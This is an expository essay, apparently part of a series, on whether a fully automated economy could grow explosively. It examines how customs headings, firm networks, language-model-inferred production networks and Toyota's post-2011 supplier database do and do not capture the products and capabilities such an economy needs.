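The third part of the series estimates how much faster the economy could grow using methods that already exist or once did. Automated firms would not need offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs. They could run every plant closer to the standard of the best ones, and build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. These changes, along with a shift towards methods that use more labour and less equipment, bring Binder's central estimate of the growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, or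 a doubling every four to eight months. He is most confident about the effect of eliminating offices. The other changes depend on figures that he extrapolates well beyond the range in which economists measured them.

Part of the increase comes from reviving old methods. Using American tables going back to 1947, Binder allowed each good to be made by the cheapest method from any of five years. A steel mill of 1947 employed far more people than a modern one but needed less equipment per tonne of steel, so it becomes the better choice once labour is nearly free. He could compare only 97 of the 398 headings with older tables, because most goods have changed too much or have no older equivalent.

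The fastest-growing version of this economy combines production methods from several decades. Only the 2017 recipes can supply robots and computers, while much of the heavy industry uses the oldest recipes. This mixed economy grows faster than the slower version, but its robots must know how to build and run more kinds of plant. Measured by the number of capabilities needed, it is therefore harder to set up.

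### Objections and replies

Critics have mostly argued about whether automation would be complete and how quickly it would spread. The forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, remarked that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right about the growth calculation, which assumes full automation.

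In the preliminary draft *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti argue that "weak links" restrain a growth explosion. A weak link is a task that improves slowly and holds back everything that depends on it. Binder's essay does not respond to their paper, but it answers the same kind of objection. He argues that if people must still do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He expects someone to have automated the last task by then.

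This reply works for a shortage of workers, who can move from one task to another, but not for a missing input. If nobody in the economy can make bearings of the required precision, moving 19 out of 20 workers into the bearing factory will not help until they have learned to make them and built the machines. AI systems might learn quickly, but how long this would take depends on how many such gaps there are.

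Binder also thinks slow adoption would delay the explosion by a few years at most, which is small next to the uncertainty about when AI could do the work at all. He doesn't expect strict regulation to prevent it, because the profits would be so large that some state or country would allow the robots even if others did not.

Semiconductors are the most likely candidate for a specific bottleneck. Binder doubts they would be one because they make up a small share of the physical capital that growth requires, even under pessimistic cost assumptions. He has conceded that he might be missing such a bottleneck because it sits inside a larger sector. A small share is weak evidence against a bottleneck, though, as with the chip in the robot joint described earlier.

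### A test on Hungarian firms

With records of individual firms, researchers can check how much information is lost when firms are grouped into industries. *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2023) does this using 243,399 Hungarian firms and 1,104,141 supply links from 2019, nearly the whole domestic network.

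They first measured how similar firms in the same industry are by comparing, for each pair, how much of their spending went to the same supplying industries. The overlap averaged only 23.5 per cent, and it averaged 19.3 per cent for the industries they sold to. Firms with many suppliers were more alike, but even among those with more than 35 suppliers the typical overlap was about a third. These figures probably exaggerate the differences somewhat. The data omit imports, so two firms that use the same part look different if one of them buys it abroad. They also record only the main activity of firms that make several things.

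In an invented economy similar to one that Diem and colleagues use, the parts industry has three firms. If one of them fails, the industry might lose a quarter of its output. An input-output table spreads that loss over all the industry's customers in proportion to what they buy, but the loss actually falls entirely on the failed firm's own customers. The customers of the other two firms are unaffected.

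Diem and colleagues then simulated the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. They set each firm's initial loss of production equal to its cut in staff between January and May 2020. A firm that produced less also delivered less to its customers and bought less from its suppliers. Those firms cut back in turn, until production settled at a new level. They ran the same simulation on a network of 86 industries, made by adding up the firms, and kept each industry's initial loss the same as in the firm-level simulation.

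The economy lost 11.5 per cent of its output in the firm-level version and 9.6 per cent in the industry version. Across 1,000 variations that kept each industry's total initial loss the same but distributed it differently among its firms, the firm-level losses ranged from 10.5 to 15.3 per cent. The industry version gave 9.6 per cent every time because the industry totals did not change. It underestimated the firm-level loss by 18.7 per cent on average and by 37.1 per cent at worst.

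Errors for single industries were larger, and some of the largest were in industries that matter most for robots. The industry version underestimated losses by 59.5 per cent in computers and electronics, 53.5 per cent in machinery and 50.3 per cent in fabricated metals. Those three industries make up about 30 per cent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. The industry version overestimated losses in some other industries, by as much as 150 per cent in services that support finance and insurance.

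In the main simulation, firms could not replace some inputs with more of others. Diem and colleagues ran it again on the assumption that they always could, so that losing an input reduced a firm's output only in proportion to that input's share of spending. The range of losses for the whole economy narrowed to between 9.5 and 10.8 per cent, though losses in some single industries still varied a great deal. Much of the spread in the first simulation therefore came from inputs that mattered more to production than their share of spending would indicate, and a table in dollars does not show which inputs these are.

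The 37 per cent error comes from simulating a sudden shock in which firms keep their existing suppliers, so it should not be applied to Binder's doubling time. A growing economy has months or years to find new suppliers or build them. Diem and colleagues expect grouping firms to distort estimates of growth even more than estimates of shocks, but they did not test this.

Their firm-level network is also less detailed than it looks. Like most such records, the data do not name products, so they had to assume that each firm makes one product, determined by its industry code. Two firms with the same code are therefore interchangeable as suppliers in the simulation, even if one makes bearings for bicycles and the other for jet engines.

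## Counting distinct products

Industry codes are coarse, so a natural remedy is to count products. Customs offices, statisticians, armies and parts dealers all keep product lists, and the length of each list depends mostly on its purpose.

### From four thousand to fifteen million

| List | Entries | What one entry is |
|---|---|---|
| Prodcom, the EU's list for its survey of industrial production | about 4,000 | a group of industrial goods |
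| Harmonized System (HS), 2022 edition | 5,612 | a group of traded goods |
| HS, 2028 edition | 5,852 | a group of traded goods |
| US tariff, ten-digit lines, 2026 | 19,738 | a subdivision of an HS group |
| EU chemical registrations | about 23,000 | a substance that firms make or import by the tonne |
| US chemical inventory | about 86,000 | a substance in use now or in the past |
| McMaster-Carr, an American catalogue of industrial parts | about 700,000 | one part in one size and material |
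| NATO stock numbers | over 15 million | one item that armed forces store and reorder |

The World Customs Organization (WCO), an intergovernmental body in Brussels, maintains the HS. Its six-digit groups are called subheadings and the four-digit groups above them headings, though economists often call both headings. The 2022 edition is still in force, and *The 2026 Harmonized Tariff Schedule of the United States (HTS) Item Count* (2026), a tally by the US International Trade Commission, gives it 5,612 subheadings. The WCO's own totals differ slightly. Its magazine gave 5,609 and noted that 212 economies used the system (WCO 2022). The WCO's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028* puts the next edition at 5,852 after 428 additions and 172 deletions, which implies 5,596 in the current one.

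Countries may add their own digits to six-digit product codes. The United States has 11,414 eight-digit lines and 19,738 ten-digit lines. USITC counted 19,230 ten-digit lines in 2022, so the number of products counted at ten digits rose by 508 in four years, while the number of six-digit and eight-digit lines stayed the same.

Eurostat's *Glossary:PRODCOM* describes the EU's Prodcom list as having about 4,000 headings for industrial goods and some industrial services. The Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia counts exactly 4,043 for 2022. Prodcom records what factories make, including goods they sell domestically, so it measures production more closely than customs data do. It also has gaps, because Eurostat acknowledges that national offices can never be sure they have found every producer of a given good.

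The longest lists are long mainly because they count each size separately. A parts catalogue has separate entries for a 10 mm steel screw and the same screw at 12 mm, and an army would give them separate stock numbers, although the same machines can make both. The HS puts them under one heading with most other screws and bolts. Chemical inventories avoid this problem but contain many substances that nobody sells any more. The US Environmental Protection Agency's inventory lists 86,000 substances, of which the agency marks only about 42,000 as active.

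### How a product gets its own heading

There are too many goods to give each its own customs code. WCO's presentation *The Harmonized System* (2018) puts the number of traded products at many millions and explains that the HS groups goods instead of listing them. Each code narrows the group in steps. In 8482.10, the code for ball bearings, 84 is the chapter for machinery, 8482 covers ball and roller bearings, and the last two digits identify ball bearings. The fifth and sixth digits allow at most nine subdivisions each, and some groups of chemicals and fish are close to that limit, according to WCO's *The Exploratory Study on a Possible Strategic Review of the Harmonized System*.

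A new heading begins with a proposal from a government, a WCO body or another intergovernmental organisation. According to WCO's *The Review Cycle of the Harmonized System* (2024), companies cannot submit proposals, so they have to persuade a government or an intergovernmental organisation to do so. A sub-committee must then agree on the wording, and a committee of member countries must pass it by a two-thirds majority.

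WCO's Council approves all the changes together at the end of each cycle, normally every five years. Countries then have six months to object and two years to update their laws and computer systems (WCO's *Amending the HS* describes the steps). The next edition after 2028 is due in 2033, and the United States is already asking for suggestions. A new kind of robot with no heading in the 2028 edition will therefore share one with other machines until 2033 at the earliest, although individual countries can give it a national code sooner.

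One test for a new heading is the volume of trade. In 1999 a product needed world trade of about US$20 million a year to justify a six-digit heading, and European delegates wanted to raise the limit to US$50 million. WCO's *Proposal to Increase the Threshold for the Creation or Deletion of Subheadings* (1999) reported that 377 existing headings had fallen below US$20 million in 1998, and that 931, about 18 per cent of the list, had fallen below US$50 million. Committees could keep a small heading if members asked them to. The edition that came out of that review, in 2007, had 5,052 headings, down from 5,224 in 2002, but this does not mean that factories had stopped making 172 kinds of goods.

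Governments also create headings for things they worry about. A 2018 WCO presentation states, "We name and count what we value, (or worry) about." The 2028 edition adds headings for ambulances, medical ventilators, vaccines against particular diseases and drinking straws, because governments want to prepare for health emergencies and reduce plastic waste. Most of these goods existed long before they had their own codes.

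A large trade does not guarantee a product its own heading either. Solar cells shared one with light-emitting diodes until 2022, even though world trade in the combined group averaged more than $50 billion a year (Steenblik 2020, *Code Shift*). Cars have had catalytic converters since the mid-1970s, but the HS first named them in its 2022 edition. That edition also gave edible insects their own heading, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had requested to monitor food security, according to the WCO.

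Goods without their own heading go into a residual heading, usually labelled "Other". These goods are too new or too little traded to stand alone, or nobody has proposed separating them. When trade in a good shrinks, the WCO often merges its heading into "Other". A country that exports ten kinds of unusual machine under the same residual heading is therefore counted as exporting one product. A residual heading can also be empty, and the WCO removed one for blood and immunological products after its committee decided that nothing belonged in it (WCO 2020).

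### Eight headings for trousers, one for gear-making machines

Woven trousers and shorts take up eight HS headings, while machines that cut, grind or finish gears share one. Men's and boys' trousers and shorts have separate headings for wool, cotton, synthetic fibres and everything else, and women's and girls' have the same four. A clothing factory could make all eight kinds with the same cutting tables and sewing machines. The gear heading includes machines that shave metal away with a worm-shaped cutter, machines that chisel out each tooth, and machines that grind hardened teeth to their final shape.

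The machinery chapter has about 500 headings, more than any other chapter and more than twice as many as clothing. The imbalance arises because those headings have to cover a much greater variety of products.

The age of the HS is part of the explanation. The WCO took most of the four-digit structure from a 1959 customs list, which followed a League of Nations list of 1931. Steenblik notes that the first HS reflected the goods that dominated world trade at the time, particularly among rich countries. Those countries also protected their farmers and textile mills with high duties, and until 2005 many of them set import quotas by type of garment, so their customs offices needed to distinguish between types of shirt. UN agencies have since asked for more detail on food, such as separate headings for particular fish.

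Customs officers also have to be able to check what they classify. The WCO advises anyone proposing a heading to describe objective characteristics that officials can identify at the border, rather than how people use the good. Laboratory tests can distinguish cotton from polyester or cod from haddock, but it is much harder to inspect a crated grinding machine and tell how accurately it grinds. This probably helps explain why headings for machines include so little about performance.

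Headings are updated only when someone submits a proposal, so some become outdated. The WCO's study of the system gives the example of the heading for portable computers, which covers anything that has a screen and keyboard and weighs up to 10 kg. That limit once separated portable machines from desktops but no longer reliably does.

### Bearings, machine tools and robots

The headings that matter most to a robot builder are among the broadest:

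| HS heading | Goods it combines |
|---|---|
| Ball bearings (8482.10) | bearings for skateboards, dental drills, machine-tool spindles and robot joints |
| Gears, gearboxes and ball screws (8483.40) | conveyor gearboxes, precision robot reducers, and the screws that position a cutting tool |
| Machining centres (8457.10) | basic three-axis machines and five-axis machines that can cut turbine blades |
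| Industrial robots not specified elsewhere (8479.50) | small assembly arms and arms that lift hundreds of kilograms |
| Machines for making chips (8486.20) | machines that print circuit patterns, etch silicon, deposit thin films and implant atoms |

The HS has six headings for complete ball and roller bearings, divided mainly by the shape of the rolling part, and two for their components. None of them distinguishes bearings by precision, speed or steel quality. Many robot joints contain a strain-wave gear, a compact reducer that needs a ball bearing whose rings flex as it turns. That bearing falls under the same heading as a skateboard bearing, so trade statistics count the two as one product.

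A single heading can cover products of very different precision. A loose polished steel ball 5 mm across counts as a bearing ball if its diameter is within 0.05 mm of the stated size, but the balls in a precision bearing match one another to within a fraction of a thousandth of a millimetre. A count of headings therefore makes a maker of crude balls look as capable as a maker of very accurate ones.

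Prodcom does not help here because it also has only one entry for ball bearings, although it separates marble from travertine chippings (Eurostat's *PRODCOM List 2024* (2024)).

For lathes and many other machine tools, the HS separates computer-controlled machines from the rest. This distinction is useful, but it leaves out accuracy, size and the number of directions in which the tool can move. Even broad machine-tool headings can cover little trade by value. Broaching machines, which pull or push a toothed bar through metal to cut slots, were on the WCO's 1999 list of headings that a US$50 million limit would have put at risk of deletion. Low trade in these machines does not make it easier for a factory to use another kind instead.

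Robots are spread across several headings. The main one covers only industrial robots not classified elsewhere. Robots for lifting and handling have had their own heading since 2022. Welding robots are classified with welding machines, and paint-spraying robots with sprayers. A country that exports only welding robots could therefore have no exports under either robot heading. Adding the welding and spraying headings would include many machines that are not robots.

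### How many products a country exports

Despite these problems, researchers often use export records to compare what countries can make, because nearly every country reports them in the same categories. Hausmann and Hidalgo (2011), in *The Network Structure of Economic Output*, compared three countries that each had about 15 million people in 2000:

| | Cameroon | Chile | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
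| Income per person, 2000 | $635 | $4,917 | $24,180 |
| Products exported in 2000, out of 772 | 91 (12%) | 487 (63%) | 745 (96%) |
| HS headings exported in 2009, out of 5,111 | 1,009 (20%) | 2,910 (57%) | 5,002 (98%) |

The countries rank in the same order on both lists, and the differences are large enough that no reasonable choice of list would reverse it. But the Netherlands exported about eight times as many products as Cameroon on the short list and only five times as many on the long one. The years and data sources also differ, so the change in the ratio does not come from the level of detail alone.

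These counts include every product with exports above zero, so one crate of spanners counts as much as a billion dollars of aircraft parts. If a mining company brings a drill into Cameroon for a project and later sells it abroad, the sale can count as an export of drilling equipment even though nobody in Cameroon makes drills. In much of their other work, Hausmann and Hidalgo use a stricter test and count a product only if the country exports it competitively.

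Re-exports distort the figures more systematically. These are goods that a country imports and then sells abroad largely unchanged. They make up roughly half of Dutch goods exports by value, because so much of Europe's trade passes through Rotterdam. Only 109 headings had no Dutch exports in 2009, but the number of products the Netherlands doesn't produce is surely larger. It grows no commercial cocoa or natural rubber, for example, but it sells both to its neighbours. Hong Kong is a more extreme case, since nearly everything it exports was made elsewhere.

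Re-exports push trading hubs towards the top of the scale, where a product count cannot distinguish a country that makes nearly everything from one that handles nearly everything. Cameroon's figure may also be too high, since its port at Douala serves Chad and the Central African Republic as well, but the Dutch figure could be off by far more.

The best correction is to subtract re-exports, but many countries don't report them separately. Some analysts instead count a product only if a country exports more of it than it imports. This removes most re-exports, but also goods that a country makes in quantity and uses even more of at home. A country that exports $5 billion of machine tools and imports $6 billion would appear to make none. In Europe, comparing exports with Prodcom's production figures avoids that mistake, although the matching is approximate because trade and production statistics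 classify goods differently.

### What customs records leave out

According to Steenblik, countries use the HS to classify over 98 per cent of world trade in goods. That figure covers only goods that cross borders, and some important goods rarely do. Ready-mixed concrete starts to set within hours, so builders buy it locally. Steelworks pour molten iron from one furnace into another without selling it. A chip plant processes its own half-finished wafers, and customs officers see only the finished chips.

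Trade statistics also omit tools that a factory makes for itself, which is a larger gap for anyone planning automated industry. To stamp a car door, a press needs a pair of steel dies in the shape of that door. If the carmaker buys the dies abroad, they appear in the statistics, but if its own toolroom makes them, there is no sale to record. The same applies to the clamps that hold parts in place for welding and to special machines that a manufacturer builds to its own design. Toolmaking is one of the skills a robot economy would need most, and a country could be good at it without exporting dies.

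Many services that factories need are missing as well, including instrument calibration, materials testing and product design. Prodcom includes some services, such as repair and installation, but the HS covers only goods. Hausmann and Hidalgo tested whether this gap affected their results by using data on the industries in each Chilean municipality, including services and goods that are not traded. They found a similar pattern, with places that host many industries also hosting the rarer ones. This supports their use of exports to compare places, but export data still omit services and untraded goods.

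Omitting goods sold only at home probably matters less than it seems for large industrial countries, since they export at least small amounts of almost everything they make in volume. It matters more for countries with closed or protected markets.

### When product counts stand in for capabilities

A product count overstates capabilities when one process makes many products. Cod and haddock have separate headings, but a plant that freezes one can freeze the other. Eight headings for trousers represent roughly one set of skills. An oil refinery separates crude oil into petrol, jet fuel, diesel and other products in the same column, so an economy can hardly learn to make one without the others.

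The count understates capabilities when one heading covers many processes. In the robot joint described earlier, the lubricant and its base oil come from different processes but usually fall under the same HS heading. The problem is much more serious for chip-making machines, which also share a heading. A lithography machine prints patterns with precisely focused light, while an implanter fires charged atoms into silicon, and the firms that build one can't readily build the other. An economy that could make everything in the HS except chip-making machines would still have 5,611 of the 5,612 headings.

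These errors might partly cancel out in a worldwide total, but they will not for an economy of robots. Such an economy has little use for trousers or frozen haddock, where the HS overstates the variety of skills, and depends heavily on bearings, gears, machine tools and chips, where the HS understates it. Dropping food and clothing from the list would remove much of the overcount and make the remaining undercount easier to see.

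A more detailed list does not solve the problem by itself, because officials add detail for their own reasons. American ten-digit lines, for instance, separate denim trousers from corduroy ones. The 15 million NATO stock numbers distinguish bearings by specification, but they also count every length of screw. To turn any of these lists into a count of capabilities, someone would have to know how each product is made, then group products that share a process and split headings that cover several.

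## Tracing which products go into which

The HS gives ball bearings and industrial robots separate codes, but it doesn't record that robots contain bearings. Official statistics don't list such links for all five thousand or so headings, so researchers have tried to infer them from the general knowledge stored in language models and from records of what firms buy and sell.

### Asking a language model for recipes

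Fetzer, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Production Networks*, used language models to link the six-digit HS products into a network called AIPNET. They argue that the inputs of most products are either obvious or easy to find with a web search, so the hard part is collecting them for thousands of products. They started with an overly inclusive set of links, then removed the bad ones.

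To propose links, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the description of one product at a time and asked for up to 20 goods needed to make it. These could be raw materials, components or machinery, but had to be physical goods that countries trade. In another prompt, they asked for up to 20 goods that the product helps to make. They ran the exercise ten times because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

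Fetzer and colleagues had GPT-4o answer in ordinary words because it often made up HS codes when asked for them directly. To match the answers to HS headings, they used another model to turn each answer and each official description into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning. They accepted a match when the two lists had a similarity score of at least 0.75, where 1 means identical.

One answer can match several headings, so a product can have far more than 20 inputs. The diagram for wind-powered generators shows about a hundred linked headings, including seven kinds of capacitor.

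To remove bad links, they had a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, check each proposed pair. It had to answer 1 if the input "could reasonably be used in the production of the output product", and 0 if not or if unsure. They also warned it not to mistake substitutes for inputs, so butter, for example, should not count as an ingredient of margarine. The final network keeps only links that appeared in all ten runs.

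The published link count covers only the first run, which had 980,018 links among 5,633 products. That is an average of 174 inputs per product, and about 3 per cent of all possible links. The final network must be smaller, because Fetzer and colleagues chart how many products each type of good helps to make, and no type appears to average as many as 150. Every link is an input for one product and a use for another, so the average number of inputs should be below 150 too.

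For comparison, the network that Fessina and colleagues inferred from Italian trade records has about 90 inputs per good. Both figures are much higher than the number of ingredients an engineer would list for most goods.

### Checking the links

Fetzer and colleagues compared AIPNET with the American and Mexican input-output tables. They grouped its products into industries and calculated, for each pair of industries, the share of possible product links that AIPNET contains. This share explained 8 per cent of the variation in the American technical coefficients and 10 per cent in the Mexican ones.

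AIPNET was unlikely to fit the tables closely, because it counts a bolt and an engine as one link each, while the tables measure spending. The American comparison is also not fully independent, because Fetzer and colleagues chose how many runs a link had to appear in partly by checking which number best fitted the American table. The Mexican result is therefore better evidence, though still modest.

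They also replaced a growing share of AIPNET's links with random ones, and the fit with both countries' tables got steadily worse. This shows that the links contain information about production, but not how many of them are wrong. The most direct way to find out would be for engineers to check a random sample by hand. About 400 links would be enough to estimate the error rate to within five percentage points.

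Saudi Arabia and several other countries cut off trade with Qatar in 2017, which provided a different kind of test. Qatar's imports of goods that it had bought entirely from those countries fell by 44 per cent, while its imports of the inputs that AIPNET lists for those goods rose by 18 per cent. This is what one would expect if Qatar had started making the goods itself, as it did with milk. However, those figures come from a version of the network that uses four-digit headings. With six-digit products, the rise in inputs was only about 6 per cent and was not statistically significant, so the test supports the coarse links better than the detailed ones.

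*An AI-Agent Approach to Constructing Input-Output Production Networks* (2025) describes a similar method for two-digit chapters and four-digit headings, in which language-model agents infer and check the links. It reports that the network contains most of the links in the World Input-Output Database and that most of the inferred pairs agree with trade flows.

High recall is a weak test on its own, because a network that linked every product to every other would have perfect recall. The database is also coarse, and most of its industries buy at least something from most of the others. The two-digit version is of little use for robots because it puts nearly all machinery in one chapter.

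### Learning recipes from purchases

Firms' purchases give evidence that does not depend on what people have written about production. O’Clery, Radcliffe-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering the global production network from cross-border firm transactions*, used a billion international transactions among 20 million firms from 2021 to 2023. They compared what the makers of a product buy with what firms in general buy:

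$$A_{i,j} = \frac{|S_j^i|\,/\,|S_j|}{|S^i|\,/\,|S|}$$

Here $|S_j|$ is the number of firms that make product $j$, and $|S_j^i|$ is the number of those that also buy product $i$. $|S|$ is the total number of firms, and $|S^i|$ is the number of those that buy $i$. If 30 per cent of gearbox makers buy ball bearings but only 2 per cent of all firms do, the ratio is 15, so bearings are probably an input to gearboxes. If 55 per cent of gearbox makers and 50 per cent of all firms buy cardboard boxes, the ratio is only 1.1.

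The records show sales and purchases but not what happens inside a factory. O'Clery and colleagues therefore counted a firm as making a product if it sold more than the average seller of that product, and as buying an input if it bought more than the average buyer of that input. A large wholesaler could pass both tests without making anything. Their main analysis used links with a ratio of at least 2 and evidence from at least two firms, which are low thresholds.

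The method finds tools as well as ingredients. For tomatoes, it found wooden stakes, fertiliser, harvesting machines and packaging. It gives little weight to things that nearly every firm buys. This helps to distinguish one product's inputs from another's, but it is a drawback for measuring closure, because a robot economy also needs common goods such as boxes and bolts. A planner would have to add these back.

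O'Clery and colleagues found structural similarities between their network and AIPNET. These similarities are more reassuring than agreement between two language models would be, because the two networks come from very different evidence. Similar structure doesn't mean that individual links match, though. O'Clery and colleagues also found dense links among products that other researchers had assigned by hand to the supply chains of electric-vehicle batteries and semiconductors.

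A firm that buys two things in the same period may use them to make different products. *Learning Production Functions for Supply Chains with Graph Neural Networks* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the order of transactions to address this problem. Its model tracks an estimated stock of inputs for each firm and learns which inputs the firm must have used up to make what it sold. If a firm keeps selling motors long after its last delivery of rubber, rubber is probably not essential to the motors.

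Chang and colleagues' method was 6 to 50 per cent better than the strongest rival at inferring which inputs go into each product, depending on the dataset. These gains are relative, so they do not show how often the method was right. It also needs transaction records that name the products, which few countries or companies make available.

*Synthetic supply networks* (Ng, Mungo and colleagues, 2026) works around the shortage of data by generating artificial firms and supply links from public statistics. The networks match the known properties of real firm networks and the totals in input-output tables. They are useful for economic simulations but can't show which inputs a robot needs, because many different sets of recipes could produce the same totals.

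### Collecting everything upstream of a robot

With a network of products, one can carry out the first section's procedure, which lists each kind of thing once. It starts from industrial robots (HS heading 8479.50), and each round adds the direct inputs of the products already on the list.

The table gives a rough calculation of how quickly the list could grow. It uses the number of products in AIPNET but places the links at random, so the results are hypothetical. One column assumes 174 inputs per product, as in AIPNET's first run, and the other assumes ten.

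| Round | Products on the list, 174 inputs each | Products on the list, 10 inputs each |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 175 | 11 |
| 2 | 5,610 | 110 |
| 3 | 5,633 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 5,633 | 4,700 |
| 5 | 5,633 | 5,630 |

Cutting the number of inputs from 174 to ten delays the result by about two rounds but hardly changes the final count. The number of rounds depends mostly on how readily the researchers accepted links, so it is a poor measure of depth.

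In a real network, tracing a robot's inputs would not lead to every product, because the links are not random. Trousers need cloth and sewing machines, but hardly any factory uses trousers as an input, so they should never appear among the robot's inputs. All 5,633 products in AIPNET's first run belong to one connected network, but this only means that each has some link to the rest. Trousers are linked through their own inputs. O'Clery and colleagues found that textiles were only weakly connected to other manufacturing, which suggests that robots could be made without much of that industry.

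The result is very sensitive to wrong links, because the procedure follows every link. Even a network with 99 per cent of its links correct could badly inflate the count of necessary products. Suppose robots needed 3,000 of the 5,633 products, and 1 per cent of the 174 links per product wrongly pointed to random products. The 3,000 necessary products would together have about 5,200 wrong links, which would add roughly 1,600 unnecessary products in a single round. Each of these would then add its own inputs.

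### Possible inputs and necessary ones

Some of AIPNET's links are meant to show only that one product can be used to make another. Fetzer and colleagues acknowledge that for many goods the network identifies "ex ante possible usages, not actual ex post production". Their diagram for high-fat milk includes six headings for live animals, covering cattle, buffalo, goats and camels. A dairy needs only one of these species, but the upstream procedure would add them all.

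Steel creates the same problem for a robot economy. Some mills make it from iron ore and coke in a blast furnace, while others melt scrap with graphite electrodes. If a network records both methods without separating them, steel appears to need all four inputs. To find the smallest workable list, a planner would have to record which inputs are alternatives and then compare combinations of choices. Twenty choices, each between two methods, give more than a million combinations.

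The importance scores in AIPNET do not solve this. GPT-4o rated each input from 1 to 10, but Fetzer and colleagues say the scores only rank inputs within a single answer. An input scored 8 for one product can't be compared with an input scored 8 for another, so a planner couldn't drop every input below a fixed score.

Broad HS headings add more doubtful links. GPT-4o-mini judged whether a product in one heading could be an input to a product in another, so one plausible pair was enough to link two large groups of goods. Headings for miscellaneous machines and parts are especially likely to link to almost everything.

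### Missing machines and textbook recipes

Other links are missing, particularly those for machines. O'Clery and colleagues note that supply chains mapped by hand tend to concentrate on minerals and chemicals and leave out machinery and tools. AIPNET does prompt for machinery, but machinery and materials share the same 20 places, and a chip plant uses far more than 20 kinds of chemical and machine. The reverse prompt should recover some of the missing links, since a question about chip-making machines is likely to return chips.

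The diagram for wind generators includes industrial robots, a link that depends on who does the work. Firms can build wind generators with human workers and few robots, but in a robot economy the link would be necessary.

Transaction records include machines only when firms buy them from abroad. A Mexican firm's purchase of a German grinding machine appears in O'Clery and colleagues' data, but a German gear maker's purchase of the same machine does not. None of these methods reliably identifies the tools that a factory makes for itself.

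Language models also tend to repeat the standard recipe from textbooks and encyclopaedias. They are less likely to identify which additive keeps a bearing's grease stable or which grinding wheel gives a gear its final finish, because firms often keep such details secret or never write them down. Requiring a link to appear in all ten runs removes occasional mistakes, but not those repeated in every run. The model that checked the links comes from the same family as the one that proposed them, so it probably has many of the same gaps.

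The wind generator diagram may have such a gap. It lists seven kinds of capacitor but has no heading for permanent magnets, which many large turbines use, or for glass fibre, the main material in most blades. The full dataset may include them, but a robot economy that relied on the diagram would be missing a material it needs to make blades.

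## Mapping the tiers behind one manufacturer

A manufacturer can also map its supply chain by asking its direct suppliers who supplies them. Those firms ask their own suppliers the same question, and so on up the chain. The answers identify actual parts and factories, whereas language models and transaction records provide only likely links. Japanese carmakers have done this more thoroughly than most. They began after an earthquake showed them how little they knew about their indirect suppliers.

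### What Toyota did not know in March 2011

An earthquake and tsunami struck north-eastern Japan on 11 March 2011. Most of Toyota's Japanese assembly plants are in other regions and escaped damage, but the company closed all of them for two weeks because it could not be sure of getting parts. *Implications of the Tohoku earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism* (Matsuo, 2015) explains that Toyota knew which parts its first two tiers could deliver but generally did not keep track of tier 3 or beyond. Toyota took a week to list 500 parts, from 200 locations, that would be hard to get. The list still had 150 parts in April and 30 in May.

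Jeffrey Liker, who has written a standard book on Toyota's methods, says in *How Toyota kept making cars when the chips were down* (Barrett, 2021) that the company's managers did not know their sub-suppliers' names, telephone numbers or addresses. The managers set up a war room, telephoned suppliers and stuck the details to the walls on Post-it notes.

Toyota took three weeks to establish the damage to its supply chain, according to Science & Technology Office Tokyo's *Toyota looks to develop ways to disaster-proof its supply chains*. A company spokesperson later said it took about two weeks. Four weeks after the earthquake, an analyst told WardsAuto that Toyota was just learning the names of its tier 4 and tier 5 suppliers of chemicals and resins, so neither figure covers the whole chain.

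Matsuo's figures show how much longer Toyota and Honda took to recover than Nissan:

| Cars built in Japan, change from a year earlier | Toyota | Nissan | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2011 | −62.7% | −52.4% | −62.9% |
| April | −78.4% | −48.7% | −81.0% |
| May | −54.4% | +0.8% | −53.4% |
| June | −15.9% | +1.9% | −50.6% |
| July | −12.5% | +15.3% | −18.5% |

Matsuo suggests that a single chip plant may explain the difference. Toyota had deliberately spread its orders for electronic control systems, reducing the share from its largest supplier, Denso, from 74 per cent in 1992 to 43.6 per cent in 2007. After the earthquake, Toyota discovered that all its tier 1 suppliers of these systems bought the same microcontrollers, the small chips that run engines and brakes, from one badly damaged plant. The plant belonged to the chipmaker Renesas and made about a fifth of the world's automotive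 microcontrollers. Honda's three suppliers of these systems all depended on the same plant.

WardsAuto suggests another reason for Toyota's slow recovery, that it needed a wider range of parts because it had some 70 models. Both explanations could be true, and monthly output alone is not enough to distinguish them.

### How Toyota built its supplier database

Toyota began collecting the missing information in 2011 and later worked with the IT company Fujitsu to turn it into a database called RESCUE (Reinforce Supply Chain Under Emergency).

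The database is organized by the items Toyota buys, such as headlamps. Toyota asks the tier 1 supplier of each item to identify the companies that supply it, and the supplier passes the request up the chain. The record for each step gives the company's name and the factory's name and address. A diagram in Toyota's *サプライチェーンにおける適正取引と競争力*, a presentation on fair dealing with suppliers, shows the chain for a lamp. The lamp maker buys a lens, a bracket and a rubber cover, and firms further up the chain supply resin, paint, surface treatment, rubber compound, additives and steel. Bloomberg Businessweek (2021) reported that the headlamp records included the makers of the lubricant used on the rubber pieces.

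Toyota then marks "risk items". A company spokesperson told Williams (2021, *A stronger supply chain since Fukushima*) that these have a single supplier or factory, or special specifications, materials or manufacturing methods. Toyota tries to arrange a second factory for these items in advance, redesign them so that more firms can make them, or hold more stock.

Staff can look up a company or factory by name after a fire or explosion. After an earthquake or typhoon, they can search by city or prefecture to get a list of factories to call and the items at risk.

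A map like this goes out of date whenever a supplier switches to a new source. Suppliers therefore update their entries when a new part starts production or a contact person changes, and Toyota tests the system in drills, according to *サプライチェーンのデータベース化と事前のリスク対策による初動迅速化、復旧の早期化* (2015), a case note on disaster planning from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat.

Confidentiality was the hardest part. A supplier's list of sources can reveal how it makes its product and at what cost, and carmakers are known for using such knowledge to demand lower prices. Toyota has no contract with firms beyond tier 1, so it cannot compel them to answer. It agreed with suppliers to use the data only to prepare for and respond to disasters, and it let them decide how much to disclose. Fujimoto (2019) reports in *Conclusion and Practical Implications* that Toyota also promised never to use the database in price negotiations.

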